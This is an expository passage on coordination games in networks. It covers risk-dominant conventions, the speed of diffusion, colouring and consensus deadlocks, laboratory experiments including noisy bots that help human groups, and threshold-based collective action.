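At *β* = 0.5, an agent with one A-playing neighbour chooses A by mistake ten times as often as an agent with none.

### Which convention errors favour

Young (2000), in *The Diffusion of Innovations in Social Networks*, analyses this rule with a potential function, which gives the state of the whole network a single number. In the 3-and-2 game the potential is

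*ρ* = 3 × (links between two A-players) + 2 × (links between two B-players).

As in the argument that one-at-a-time best responses must stop, one agent's switch changes this total by exactly that agent's own gain or loss.

If two states with potentials *ρ*₁ and *ρ*₂ differ only in one agent's action, then when that agent revises, it is exp(*β*(*ρ*₁ − *ρ*₂)) times as likely to choose the action that leads to the first state as the one that leads to the second. So if the population spends time in each state in proportion to exp(*βρ*), moves from the first state to the second are exactly as frequent as moves back. This holds for every such pair of states, so the proportions stay constant and are the long-run shares of time.

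The two groups of four have 13 links, so the potential is 39 when everyone plays A and 26 when everyone plays B. When only the left group plays A, the potential is 6 × 3 + 6 × 2 = 30. At *β* = 0.5 the population spends about 90 times as long on universal A as in this divided state, and 665 times as long as on universal B. At *β* = 1 the ratios are about 8,100 and 440,000. As errors become rarer, the population spends nearly all its time in the state with the highest potential, which game theorists call stochastically stable.

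In other coordination games, the two losses in Morris's formula for *q* replace the weights 3 and 2. A link between two A-players counts for *u*(A,A) − *u*(B,A), and a link between two B-players counts for *u*(B,B) − *u*(A,B). The convention with the higher potential is therefore the risk-dominant one, even if it gives lower payoffs. In the stag hunt, a stag link counts for 1 and a hare link for 1.2, so in the long run the population mostly hunts hare. Blume showed in 1993 that play under the log-linear rule concentrates on the risk-dominant convention, as *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games* (2012) recounts. Kandori, Mailath and Rob reached the same result in 1993 for a slightly different error rule, and so did Young in an earlier paper.

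Personal tastes can also lead a population away from the best outcome in the long run. In one of Young's examples, people choose between two computers. Computer A is easier to use, which is worth 8 to its owner, and each neighbour who also has one adds 1. Computer B is worth 4 to its owner for each neighbour who also has one. On a grid where everyone has four neighbours, each person gets 12 if all own A and 16 if all own B. But the potential per person is 10 for A and 8 for B, because it counts the benefit of each link once although two people receive it. People who switch consider only their own half of that benefit, so most end up with A, although everyone would be better off if all owned B.

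### Two adopters or forty

A long-run prediction is of little use if the population needs millions of years to leave its starting point. In *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, Ellison (1993) found that how fast the risk-dominant convention takes over depends on who interacts with whom.

In an example with *q* = 0.4, 100 agents start on B. All of them revise in every round, and each has a 5 percent chance of choosing wrongly. If they sit on a ring and meet only the agent on either side, two adjacent adopters of A are enough to start a takeover, as on Morris's line. There are 100 adjacent pairs, and each has a 1-in-400 chance of erring together in the first round, so such a pair is likely to appear within a few rounds. The group of A-players then grows by about one agent at each end per round. Returning the ring to B would be far harder, because errors would have to leave no two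 A-players adjacent, which requires at least 50 B-players.

If all 100 agents meet one another, a B-player needs 40 A-players among its 99 neighbours before it prefers A. The chance that 40 or more agents err in the same round is about 6 in 10²⁶. Going back from A to B takes 60 errors, which is even less likely, so A remains the long-run prediction, but the switch from B to A would take far too long to observe. Ellison concluded that history largely determines play in large populations with uniform matching, whereas evolutionary forces may determine the outcome when players interact with small sets of neighbours.

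The log-linear rule leads to the same contrast. The waiting time grows exponentially with the drop in potential that the population has to get past. On the ring, the first adopter lowers the potential by 4 and every further adopter next to existing ones raises it by 1, so the drop is 4 however large the ring is. When all 100 agents meet one another, the potential has to fall by 4,020 before it starts to rise. Part of this difference comes from the larger number of links per agent, but dividing payoffs by the number of neighbours still leaves a drop of 2 on the ring and about 41 when all agents meet.

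### Small groups as footholds

On a grid with four neighbours per agent, A cannot spread by best responses alone at *q* = 2/5, because the contagion threshold is 1/4. Errors can carry it further, but small groups of A-players tend to collapse, which Young calls the unravelling problem. A square of four A-players surrounded by B-players is stable, since each has two of its four neighbours on A. But if one of them switches to B by mistake, it loses 2, and an A-player beside it then gains by switching too. For the square to grow, an outsider has to switch to A by mistake and lose 3. The mistake with the smaller loss is more likely, so the square will probably shrink.

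A block three agents wide has a better chance of growing. To remove one side, two agents in turn must each accept a loss of 2 before the third gains by leaving. Adding a side still takes only one mistake, with a loss of 3, after which the agents alongside gain by joining. When errors are rare, blocks at least this wide are therefore more likely to grow than to shrink. Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, describe the same process on a grid and note that physicists know it as nucleation. The block needed to start it is the same size however large the grid is.

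Identifying which groups can withstand errors requires a stricter measure than Morris's cohesion, which checks members one at a time. Young's measure checks every subset of the group. A group is *r*-close-knit if, for every subset, the links from the subset's members to anyone in the group, counting each link once, number at least *r* times the sum of those members' degrees. The square of four is 1/2-cohesive but only 1/4-close-knit, because it has four internal links and its members' degrees add up to 16. A stretch of *k* agents on a ring is (*k* − 1)/(2*k*)-close-knit, which exceeds 2/5 when *k* is at least six. Each of the two groups of four is 6/13-close-knit, or about 0.46.

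If a group is more than *q*-close-knit, the potential is highest when all its members play A, even if everyone outside it plays B. Young uses this to prove that A can take over quickly in a population of any size. Even if all the outsiders are stuck on B, the group, adjusting with rare errors, comes to spend nearly all its time on A, and because it is small, this takes a limited time. Letting the outsiders choose freely can only help. If everyone belongs to such a group and no group exceeds a fixed size, the groups can all switch in parallel. The waiting time until nearly everyone plays A then has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the size of the population or on how it starts.

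### Networks that slow the change

Montanari and Saberi (2010), in *The spread of innovations in social networks*, show that the number of neighbours each agent has does not determine the speed, though Ellison's two cases might suggest that it does. They prove that, as errors become rare, the waiting time grows like exp(2*β*Γ), where Γ measures the lowest barrier on the way to the risk-dominant convention from the worst starting point. If links join only agents who are close together on a line, in a plane or in any fixed number of dimensions, Γ stays below a limit however large the population becomes. On a random network where everyone has three neighbours, Γ grows at least in proportion to the population, provided A's advantage is small enough.

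The reason is the number of links that cross the edge of a growing group. A square block with 20 agents on each side contains 400 agents, but only 80 links lead out of it. In a random network, the number of links leading out of any group of up to half the population is at least proportional to the group's size. Every new adopter of A there continues to face many B-players, and A has no sheltered interior in which to establish itself.

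Small-world networks combine local links with some long-range ones. In Montanari and Saberi's version, the chance of a link between two distant agents falls with distance raised to the power *r*. If *r* is smaller than the number of dimensions, links reach so far that Γ again grows in proportion to the population. If *r* is larger, A spreads through most of the network quickly, but small, tightly linked pockets are slow to adopt it. This delay largely disappears if one measures the time until, say, 90 percent of agents adopt A instead of all of them. In simulations with 1,000 agents on a ring, each with three long-range links, the waiting time rose steeply as *r* fell below 1.

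Conventions spread more slowly when links reach further, because distant contacts rarely have neighbours in common and so seldom give an agent enough support to switch. A disease spreads faster over such links because it needs only one contact.

### How long a division can last

The two groups of four will sooner or later both play A, since two errors on the right are enough to make the others switch. Larger groups can stay divided for much longer. Suppose each group has 20 fully linked members, with one link between the groups. A member on the right without that link switches only when at least eight others in the group have. If everyone revises once a day and errs 5 percent of the time, eight or more members on the right will err on the same day about once every 960 years. With an error rate of 1 percent, the average wait is about 240 million years.

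So someone who finds two conventions side by side cannot conclude that nobody makes errors, or that the division will soon end. Even when neither convention has an advantage, the share of time a population spends in each over the long run can mislead about how soon it will switch. *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games* explains that the long-run distribution may give two equilibria about the same weight even though a population that reaches one of them is likely to stay there for a very long time.

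These waits depend on errors being rare. *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks* (Kreindler and Young, 2012) considers agents who err more often and respond to the share of their neighbours on each action. If agents choose A at least 5 percent of the time when none of their neighbours has it, and the payoff from matching on A is over 83 percent higher than from matching on B, adoption spreads quickly on every network. While adopters are a minority, their number rises on average however they are arranged, so the population cannot get stuck for long. With a 5 percent error rate and a payoff gain of 150 percent, A spreads widely after fewer than 80 revisions per person on average. A communication technology twice as good as the old one would spread widely within seven months if people reconsidered once a week and initially chose wrongly one time in ten. A later paper, *The Speed of Innovation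 Diffusion in Social Networks*, extends the result to one-way links and to several competing innovations.

The 3-and-2 game falls outside this guarantee because A's payoff is only 50 percent higher. The shape of the network may still matter a good deal in such games, but the direction of its effect is less clear. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) disputes the view that long-range links hold back behaviours that need several adopters, arguing that this view rests on models in which errors are absent or vanishingly rare. Anyone trying to speed up a change therefore needs to know how often people depart from their best response before choosing between adding local and distant links.

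### Laboratory tests

In *Coordination on Networks*, Antonioni and colleagues tested a stag hunt on networks of 20 people. Two players earned 5 each if both chose the efficient action and 3 each if both chose the safe one. If their choices differed, the one who chose the efficient action earned 1 and the other earned 4. The safe action is risk dominant, and the efficient action has a threshold of 2/3, so a person with five neighbours should choose it only if at least four of them do.

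Each of the four sessions had 20 new participants, who played 30 periods in each of two random and two cliquish networks. Every participant had five neighbours. In the random networks, few of a participant's neighbours were linked to each other. The cliquish networks consisted of four fully linked groups of five, and each person also had one link outside their group. After each period, participants learned how many of their neighbours had chosen each action but not what those neighbours had earned, so they could not copy the most successful neighbour.

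When Antonioni and colleagues simulated best responses with a 10 percent chance of error, both kinds of network always ended on the safe action. By contrast, about 85 percent of people chose the efficient action at the start, and most groups then moved quickly to almost full coordination on it. The share choosing it did not differ significantly between the two kinds of network. Cohesion still had some effect, since two of the eight cliquish networks ended divided, with at least four of the five members of one clique on the efficient action and at least four members of another on the safe one.

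Thirty periods are too few to refute a long-run prediction, but individual choices also did not fit the rule of best response with a fixed error rate. Under that rule, the chance of choosing the efficient action should stay low until two thirds of the neighbours have chosen it and then jump. The estimated jump was only 7 to 9 percentage points, and most of the rise came gradually below the threshold, which is closer to the log-linear rule. But the log-linear rule does not account for habit, and people who had chosen the efficient action in one period were 50 to 57 percentage points more likely to choose it in the next, holding their neighbours' choices constant. Simulations that used the observed behaviour instead of best responses also showed no difference between the networks.

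Other experiments fit the theory better. *Experimental Games on Networks* (Charness, Feri and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment by Keser, Ehrhart and Berninghaus in which every participant had two neighbours, either in a closed group of three or on a ring of eight. The groups of three soon settled on the payoff-dominant action, while the rings eventually settled on the risk-dominant one. This fits Ellison's account, because on a ring the risk-dominant action can spread from one neighbour to the next. But Antonioni and colleagues describe another experiment with rings of eight in which players often ended on the payoff-dominant action, and imitation explained their choices better than best responses did.

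Charness and colleagues ran experiments with a different game. Staying inactive always paid 50, while being active paid 33.33 for each active neighbour, so being active was better only with at least two active neighbours. In one network, three people were all linked to one another, and two others were each linked to one member of that triangle. If all three members of the triangle are active, each earns about 67. If one becomes inactive by mistake, the other two earn only about 33 each, so they do better to become inactive too. Starting from inactivity, two members must become active by mistake before the third gains by joining them. Rare errors therefore favour inactivity, which takes fewer mistakes to reach.

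Forty people played this game for 40 periods in four separate pools of ten. The experimenters drew new groups of five and a new network every period, so participants did not keep the same neighbours, but they knew their position in each network. When the network contained the triangle, its members were active 74 percent of the time. Activity continued to the end in three of the four pools and stopped almost completely in the fourth.

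A little uncertainty undid much of this. In another treatment, participants knew only their number of neighbours and that the network with the triangle had an 80 percent chance of being in use. In the last ten periods, only 4 percent of those with two neighbours and 15 percent of those with three were active. Even when the chance was 95 percent, half the pools ended up inactive. An error model in which agents respond only to their neighbours' latest choices would not capture this effect, because it leaves out what people know about the rest of the network.

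Additional links helped people keep to the efficient outcome. Each network had 20 people, who knew its structure but not their own place in it. With 20 links, activity largely died out in two of three sessions. With 27 links, about nine in ten people with two neighbours were active, and so was almost everyone with more neighbours. Whether the extra links formed triangles made no significant difference.

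People did prefer safety in a version of the best-shot game. Being active cost 50, and everyone who was active or had an active neighbour received 100. On each of the five-person networks, two active people were enough for everyone to receive the 100, for total earnings of 400, but all the pools settled mainly on an equilibrium with three, which earned 350. If one of the three stops being active, usually only that person loses out, whereas if one of the two stops, others lose out as well. Charness and colleagues cite a proof by Boncinelli and Pin that the equilibria with the most active players are the ones that survive rare errors, provided active players err much more often than inactive ones.

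## Deadlock in colouring and consensus games, and how bots can break it

Many experiments with people offer one shared prize for a collective result instead of a payoff on every link. In the consensus game, everyone must choose the same colour. In the colouring game, each player must choose a colour that none of their neighbours has. Players usually see only their neighbours' colours, and they can change their own at any time.

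Colouring models situations in which neighbours conflict if they make the same choice. *An Experimental Study of the Coloring Problem on Human Subject Networks* (Kearns, Suri and Montfort, 2006) gives the example of assigning rooms to university classes, where each room is a colour and two classes are linked if their times overlap. Experimenters normally allow only the minimum number of colours needed to solve the network. Finding a solution can then be very hard, even for a computer with a full map of the network. By contrast, anyone who could address the whole group would solve the consensus game by naming a colour.

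Players who cannot see the whole network can follow a greedy rule and choose the colour that currently conflicts with the fewest neighbours. Neighbours conflict when they have the same colour in the colouring game, or different colours in the consensus game. The greedy rule can lead to deadlock, where the network has not reached its goal but no player can reduce their own conflicts by changing colour alone.

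### A deadlock with six players

Suppose there are two colours and neighbours must differ. Two players in the middle are neighbours, and each has two more neighbours on the outside:

```
blue              blue
     \           /
      red --- red
     /           \
blue              blue
```

The only conflict is between the two red players. If the one on the right switched to blue, it would match both of its outer neighbours and have two conflicts instead of one. The outer players have no conflicts and no reason to move. Jones, Pauls and Fu (2021), in *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents*, call this network a bowtie, and it is the smallest in which greedy agents with two colours can get stuck. They checked all 46,080 combinations of starting colours and order of moves and found that 29 in every 120, or about 24 percent, end in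 deadlock.

To escape the deadlock, the players must pass through a state with more conflicts. If the red player on the right switches to blue anyway, the number of conflicts rises from one to two. Its outer neighbours then gain by switching to red, one after the other, and the number falls to one and then to zero.

The consensus game has an equivalent deadlock. If the right-hand middle player and the two outer players on the left each switch colour, the three players on the left are all red and the three on the right are all blue. Each middle player keeps its colour because two of its three neighbours share it. The same conversion works on every network that can be properly coloured with two colours, as Jones and Winkeler (2026) recount in *Counting Strict Gridlock on Graphs*. A deadlock in the consensus game is therefore the same as two conventions surviving side by side in cohesive groups,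 except that the players in the deadlock earn nothing.

### Colouring experiments in Pennsylvania

Kearns, Suri and Montfort ran 38 colouring games with 55 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania. Each game had 38 players and lasted at most five minutes. Four of the six networks were a plain ring, a ring with 5 random links added across it, a ring with 20 such links, and a ring with two "leaders" who had very many links. The other two grew by preferential attachment, in which each new member is more likely to link to members who already have many links. This produces a few highly connected hubs.

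| Network | Colours | Links per player | Games solved | Average duration | Colour changes by a simple program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ring | 2 | 2 | 5 of 6 | 144 s | 378 |
| Ring with 5 extra links | 2 | 2.3 | 7 of 7 | 121 s | 687 |
| Ring with 20 extra links | 2 | 3.1 | 6 of 6 | 66 s | 8,265 |
| Ring with two leaders | 2 | 3.8 | 7 of 7 | 41 s | 8,797 |
| Preferential attachment, 2 links per newcomer | 3 | 3.8 | 2 of 6 | 220 s | 1,744 |
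| Preferential attachment, 3 links per newcomer | 4 | 5.7 | 4 of 6 | 155 s | 4,703 |

Players were surprisingly slow to solve the plain ring. It has only two solutions, each alternating between the colours, and different stretches of the ring can start on different ones. Where two stretches meet, two neighbours share a colour, and either of them would still have one conflict after switching. The conflict can therefore only drift along the ring until it meets another and both disappear. Extra links give each player more neighbours to differ from, but Kearns and colleagues suggest that the links help the group because conflicts have a shorter distance to travel.

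The ring networks' order of difficulty was reversed when a simple program coloured them. The program repeatedly picked a random player with a conflict and gave that player a free colour, or a random one if none was free. It needed more changes on networks with more links, so a network's difficulty can depend on the procedure used to colour it.

People had the most trouble on the networks with hubs, partly because of what they could see. Showing players the colours of the whole network, as some games did, sped up play on the rings, where the alternating pattern is easy to recognise. On the networks with hubs, players failed all four games with the full view but solved six of the eight in which they saw only their own neighbourhood. The full view may have overloaded players or distracted them from their own conflicts.

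Players earned $5 for each successful game. In one session everyone was paid if the whole network succeeded, and in the other each player was paid for ending with a different colour from their neighbours. Kearns and colleagues found no noteworthy difference between the sessions. This doesn't show that people with opposed interests would coordinate equally well, because both schemes paid everyone for a full solution.

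Many players said they had created conflicts on purpose, even when they had none, because the game seemed stuck. The records contain 181 such moves, not counting those that a slow reaction could explain. Some players also switched repeatedly between two colours to signal to their neighbours that both were free, though it is unclear whether anyone understood the signal. Cebrian, Paturi and Ricketts (2012), in *Experimental study of the impact of historical information in human coordination*, found that how players resolve a conflict depends on its recent history as well as the current colours.

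### Consensus on the same networks

In *Behavioral dynamics and influence in networked coloring and consensus*, Judd, Kearns and Vorobeychik (2010) had 36 students play both games on the same 18 networks. Everyone earned $2 if the group succeeded within three minutes, and nothing otherwise. The basic network was a chain of six fully linked cliques, with six players in each. The experimenters moved links inside the cliques to random players elsewhere. They varied the chance of moving each link from zero to one, so the networks ranged from the original chain to an almost random network.

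The players solved all 18 colouring games and 17 of the 18 consensus games, but moving links sped up consensus and slowed down colouring. When the cliques were mostly intact, each one quickly agreed on a colour in the consensus game. For most of the remaining time, the cliques disagreed with one another over two or three of the nine available colours.

In the colouring game, intact cliques probably helped because their members could see one another and work out who should take which colour. Moving links also broke up the cliques that had made six colours necessary, so players on the more random networks may have had fewer colours to choose from. Judd and colleagues reproduced the reversal with simulated agents that followed the greedy rule, so it doesn't depend on anything specific to people.

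### Counting the dead ends in a network

A network's links determine how many ways it can get stuck, and Jones and Winkeler show how to count these ways for the consensus game. They call a state strict gridlock if it contains at least two colours and every agent's colour is more common among its neighbours than any other colour. A complete network has no such states, for the same reason that it cannot sustain two conventions.

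In a strict gridlock, an agent with one neighbour must match it, and an agent with two must match both, because two neighbours with different colours would be tied. Each colour therefore needs at least three agents. A connected network of 30 agents can get stuck with at most ten colours, and the bowtie with at most two.

With two colours, only two of the bowtie's 64 states are strict gridlocks, one with the left half red and the other with the left half blue. Yet about 24 percent of random starts lead to one of them. The number of gridlocks in a network therefore doesn't measure how often a group will reach one.

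Small changes in the links can create or remove dead ends without changing the groups. Jones and Winkeler compare two networks of 25 agents, each divided into five cliques of five. In both networks, four links join every pair of cliques. One member of each clique has no outside links, and the other members have four each. The networks differ only in which members the links between cliques connect.

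In one network of five cliques, four members of each clique have one link to each of the other cliques. If two cliques are red and three are blue, each of these members in a red clique has five red neighbours, four in their own clique and one in the other red clique, and only three blue ones. Everyone in the blue cliques has a majority of blue neighbours. There are ten ways to choose the two cliques and two ways to assign the colours, which gives 20 strict gridlocks.

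In the other network, each member with links outside its clique has two to one clique and two to another. If both of those cliques have the opposite colour, the member has four neighbours of each colour and can switch. With two colours, every way of dividing the cliques leaves at least one member with such a tie, so the network has no strict gridlocks. Standard methods for finding communities can barely distinguish the two networks, because they rely on the number of links within and between groups.

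A network without strict gridlocks can still fail to reach consensus. Suppose two groups have settled firmly on different colours, and an agent between them has one neighbour in each. The agent is always tied and may switch back and forth forever, while neither group changes. This state is not a strict gridlock because the agent has no single best colour. Finding all such cases would require following the process over time instead of checking one state at a time.

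### When players prefer different colours

The players in these consensus games didn't care which colour won. In *Behavioral experiments on biased voting in networks*, Kearns, Judd and colleagues (2009) gave 36 students financial reasons to prefer different colours. The students played 81 one-minute games with two colours, and nobody earned anything unless all 36 agreed. Some players would earn $1.25 if everyone chose red and $0.75 if everyone chose blue, and for others the amounts were reversed. Players with strong preferences would earn $1.50 for their preferred colour and $0.50 for the other. All the networks had about 101 links, so only their arrangement varied.

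The students reached agreement in 55 of the 81 games. In 54 of the games, half the players preferred each colour. Of these, they agreed in 14 of 18 when most links ran between the two camps, but in only 17 of 36 when links ran mostly within the camps or were evenly balanced. Players who could see opposition to their preferred colour tried the other one earlier. Hubs also helped groups agree, although they had made colouring harder. Groups agreed in 20 of 27 games on preferential-attachment networks, which have hubs, and in 11 of 27 on random ones.

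In the other 27 games, the experimenters gave the 6, 9 or 14 best-connected players a preference for one colour and everyone else a preference for the other. The groups agreed in 24 of these games, always on the well-connected minority's colour. The majority's colour usually took an early lead. But a few well-connected players who hold to one colour can make it look popular to many others at once, because each of them appears in many neighbourhoods.

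Agreement also depended on how strongly each camp preferred its colour. Groups agreed in 22 of 27 games when one camp cared strongly and the other weakly, in 19 of 27 when both cared weakly, and in 14 of 27 when both cared strongly. When only one camp cared strongly, the group chose that camp's colour in 18 of the 22 agreements.

Players in Kearns and colleagues' voting games could not profit from staying divided, whereas players in Broere and colleagues' game could. The voting games therefore show who gives way when everyone needs a single outcome, but not whether two groups would merge if each could do well alone.

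Giese, Gaisbauer and colleagues (2023) tested the advantage of well-connected players on a smaller scale in *The role of position in consensus dynamics of polarizable networks*. In each of 156 online groups of seven, two members had different colours, and each could earn an extra 50 cents if the group agreed on theirs. The better-connected of the two won 68 percent of the 40 agreements in which they had different numbers of neighbours. Groups took longest to agree when the two opponents had the same number of neighbours and could not see each other. The advantage was much smaller than in the Pennsylvania games, but the differences in connections were small too, and each side had only one committed player.

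### Three bots in a group of twenty

Errors can move a population out of a state that best responses would preserve, and the Pennsylvania students sometimes made errors on purpose. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) tested whether software could help a group by making such errors. Judd and colleagues' results gave some reason for doubt, since players who often changed colour tended to have less influence on their neighbours.

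Shirado and Christakis recruited 4,000 people online for 230 colouring games. Each game used three colours and a new network of 20 positions built by preferential attachment. The networks had between 6 and 13,824 solutions each, and groups had five minutes to find one. If a group succeeded, each player received a bonus of up to $3, which shrank as time passed. If it failed, nobody received the bonus.

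Thirty games had only human players. In another 180, the experimenters replaced three people with bots, software agents that followed a fixed rule, without telling the other players. Every 1.5 seconds, each bot checked its neighbours' colours and switched if another colour would reduce its conflicts. Some bots did only this, while others ignored their neighbours 10 or 30 percent of the time and picked one of the three colours at random. At 10 percent, a bot made a random pick about every 15 seconds. One pick in three was the colour the bot already had, so the three bots together made a random change about every 7.5 seconds.

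The experimenters also varied where the bots sat. Central bots took the three positions with the most neighbours, peripheral bots took the three with the fewest, and randomly placed bots could take any position. The experimenters ran 20 games for each of the nine combinations of three noise levels and three placements.

| Placement | No noise | 10% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 12 solved (*P* = 0.827) | 17 solved (*P* = 0.015) | 10 solved (*P* = 0.350) |
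| Random | 9 solved (*P* = 0.257) | 11 solved (*P* = 0.560) | 10 solved (*P* = 0.362) |
| Peripheral | 10 solved (*P* = 0.517) | 13 solved (*P* = 0.579) | 14 solved (*P* = 0.285) |

People alone solved 20 of their 30 games, with a median time of 232.4 seconds. Groups with central bots and 10 percent noise solved 17 of 20, with a median time of 103.1 seconds, which is 55.6 percent shorter. Each *P* value is the probability of seeing at least as large a difference in solving speed from the people-only games if the bots had no effect.

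### How the bots changed play between people

Shirado and Christakis classed a conflict as unresolvable if neither of the two players could fix it with a single move. Central bots without noise reduced the number of conflicts but made the unresolvable ones last longer. Central bots with 30 percent noise shortened the unresolvable conflicts but created more conflicts overall. Only central bots with 10 percent noise reduced both the number of conflicts and the duration of the unresolvable ones.

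The bots also affected how people behaved towards one another. Alongside bots that never erred, people made fewer random-looking choices and got stuck, particularly those with a middling number of neighbours. Bots with 30 percent noise unsettled the whole network, including players at the edge. With 10 percent noise, well-connected people experimented more, while those at the edge became steadier. Unresolvable conflicts became shorter even on links between two people with no bot neighbours.

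The noisier the bots, the less satisfied their neighbours were with them, even though the groups with 10 percent noise did best. People judge an erratic neighbour by the conflicts it causes, and cannot see a deadlock clearing elsewhere in the network.

In the last 20 games, three central positions kept fixed colours taken from a known solution. Finding such colours requires a map of the network. In simulations, three colours chosen at random would have made the puzzle impossible to solve 62 percent of the time. The groups solved 18 of these games. Their solution times did not differ significantly from those of groups with central bots and 10 percent noise (*P* = 0.675), and Shirado and Christakis conclude that the bots were equally effective. That conclusion is a little too strong, because a moderate difference could easily go undetected with only 20 games in each condition.

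A follow-up repeated the best combination with 340 new people on the same 20 networks. This time, the screen showed which neighbours were bots but did not explain how they behaved. Games took about 153 seconds, compared with 103 before, but the difference was not significant (*P* = 0.435). One player tried to work mainly with the humans, assuming that the bots knew what they were doing. Another kept changing colour to help the bots find one that suited their other neighbours. The follow-up found no clear evidence that labelling the bots removed their benefit, but it did not retest whether bots help, because it included no new games with only people.

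### How much weight the result can bear

Only one of the nine comparisons with people alone was significant (*P* = 0.015). If bots made no difference and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one *P* value below 0.05 would be about 37 percent. This figure is rough because all nine tests used the same 30 human games. A common correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which would require a *P* value below 0.0056, and the result does not meet that threshold. But some networks were much easier than others, and adjusting for the number of solutions lowers the *P* value to 0.005, just below the threshold.

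Before making the nine comparisons, Shirado and Christakis tested whether all the conditions could have the same pattern of solution times, and rejected this at *P* = 0.024. This is evidence against pure chance, but it doesn't show which conditions differ. In seven of the nine comparisons, groups with bots solved a smaller share of games than people alone did, so part of the overall difference may come from bots that hindered the players.

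In a further model comparing the 180 games with bots against one another, 10 percent noise and central placement worked in combination (*P* = 0.02), and the benefit shrank as the number of solutions grew (also *P* = 0.02). This is what one would expect if the bots help by breaking deadlocks, which should matter most on hard networks. But the model estimates 17 effects from 180 games, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the combination runs from a threefold increase in the rate of solving to a 359,000-fold one, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

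The median times are also unstable. Groups with peripheral bots and 30 percent noise had a median of 70.6 seconds, faster than the best-known combination, even though six of their 20 games went unsolved. Twelve games finished within 90 seconds, and the other two took more than four minutes.

The review *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) cites the experiment as showing that slightly noisy bots in central places speed up coordination, especially when solutions are hard to find. That is probably right for this kind of puzzle, but the halving of the median time is a poor guide to how much the bots would help another group. The players also shared a single prize, so nobody stood to lose if a bot's random move changed the solution, as someone might in a game where people want different things.

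### When agents look before they err

Jones and colleagues used simulations to study when in its decision an agent should act randomly. A randomness-first agent, like Shirado and Christakis's bots, sometimes picks a colour at random before looking at its neighbours. A memory-0 agent looks first, and picks at random only if both colours would leave it in conflict. A memory-1 agent also waits until none of its neighbours changed colour in the previous round, in case the conflict is already resolving itself.

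In the bowtie, any of the six players can break the deadlock if it is randomness-first. Suppose one outer player on the left turns red by chance. The middle player next to it now has two red neighbours and one blue, so it gains by switching to blue, provided it moves before the outer player corrects itself. The other outer player on the left then turns red, and the network is solved. Under the memory rules, the outer players never move because they have no conflict, so only the two middle players can break the deadlock.

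If each player has a probability *ρ* of being one of those who sometimes act at random, the chance that the bowtie ends in permanent deadlock is roughly

29/120 × (1 − *ρ*)⁶ for randomness-first, and 29/120 × (1 − *ρ*)² for the memory rules.

With *ρ* = 0.15, the share of bots in the 2017 experiment, this comes to about 9 percent and 17 percent. When only a few agents are willing or able to err, it helps if they also err when they have no problem of their own.

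The ranking reverses when nearly all agents can make errors. If 500 randomness-first agents choose between two colours and each picks at random 10 percent of the time, about 25 pick the wrong colour in every round, even when the network is one move from a solution. Jones and colleagues found no setting at which this rule worked well on networks of 500 agents with an average of two neighbours each. Agents following the memory-1 rule stop making errors once the conflicts end. When almost all agents followed it, they nearly always found a solution, whatever the network's size and number of links.

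In the short run, no random rule reduced conflicts faster than the greedy rule, and the random rules overtook it only later. A group that judged its members by their immediate effect would therefore drop the ones who could eventually break its deadlock.

These simulations cover only networks that can be solved with two colours, and deadlocks with three colours are larger and more complicated. Jones and colleagues also say it is unclear which rule people follow. The 181 deliberate conflicts in the Pennsylvania games are some evidence against a memory rule, which would have kept those players on the colour they had, because it didn't conflict with their neighbours' colours.

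### Later tests

No one appears to have published a direct replication of the 2017 experiment. Shirado and Christakis studied bots again in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (2020), this time in a public-goods game with 1,024 people. The bots intervened in people's choice of partners, and cooperation rose from 60.4 to 79.4 percent. This supports the broader idea that a few simple bots can change how a group behaves, but it doesn't test whether random moves break deadlocks.

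The closest later test of noise had the opposite result. *Bringing leaders of network subgroups closer together does not facilitate consensus* (Jones and Christakis, 2024) reports 216 consensus games played by 3,456 people in groups of 16. Each group had two factions of eight. Players earned $1.25 if everyone agreed on their own faction's colour and $0.75 if everyone agreed on the other. In some games, the software picked 5 or 10 percent of the eligible links at random every 15 seconds and, for each one, showed a player the wrong colour for the neighbour at the other end. Without false colours, 24 of 72 groups agreed within five minutes, compared with 18 of 72 at 5 percent and 9 of 72 at 10 percent.

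This doesn't contradict the 2017 result, because the errors were of a different kind. When a bot picks a random colour, all its neighbours see a real change and can adapt to it. A false colour misleads one player about a neighbour who hasn't changed colour, so any response is to a change that didn't happen. The two factions also had less need for added randomness, because players already showed the other side's colour more than 10 percent of the time even when only one neighbour had it.

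## Joining only if enough others will join

Three people protesting alone may all be arrested, but they would be fairly safe among thousands. Strikes and shared projects can also depend on a minimum number of participants. A person's participation threshold is the smallest number of participants, including that person, at which joining is worthwhile. In the usual model, staying at home has a payoff of 0, and joining has a payoff of 1 if enough people join and −*z* if too few do.

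Participants anywhere in the network count towards a person's threshold for joining, so links affect only what people know about one another. People also decide before anyone has acted. If they responded only to what their neighbours had already done, and everyone started at home, nobody would join unless someone did so by mistake or an organiser supplied the first participants. But people who know enough about one another's willingness to join can all start at once.

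### Four people who each need three

*Communication and Coordination in Social Networks* (Chwe, 2000) studies people who tell their neighbours whether they are willing to take part and then choose without seeing what anyone else does. In its four-person example, everyone, here called Ana, Ben, Carl and Dina, is willing as long as at least three people join. They all know the shape of the network, but each hears only from direct neighbours. Suppose nobody joins without being certain that enough others will.

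```
Square              Kite

Ana ---- Ben        Ana --- Ben
 |        |           \     /
Dina --- Carl          Carl --- Dina
```

In the square, Ana hears that Ben and Dina are willing. Including herself, she knows of three willing people, which is enough. But she hasn't heard from Carl. If Carl were unwilling, Ben would know of only two willing people, himself and Ana, because he has no link to Dina. Ben would stay at home, Dina would too for the same reason, and Ana would protest alone. She can't rule this out, so she stays at home. The others are in the same position, so nobody joins.

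In the kite, Ana hears from Ben and Carl and knows that they hear from each other, so she knows that each of them also knows of three willing people. Ben and Carl can reason in the same way, and all three join. Dina hears only from Carl. She doesn't know whether Ana and Ben are willing, so she does not join.

Both networks have four links, and Ana and Ben each have two neighbours in both. The kite works better because Ana's neighbours know each other. If Ben and Dina were also linked, Dina would join too, because Ben, Carl and Dina would form a second triangle.

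### Common knowledge

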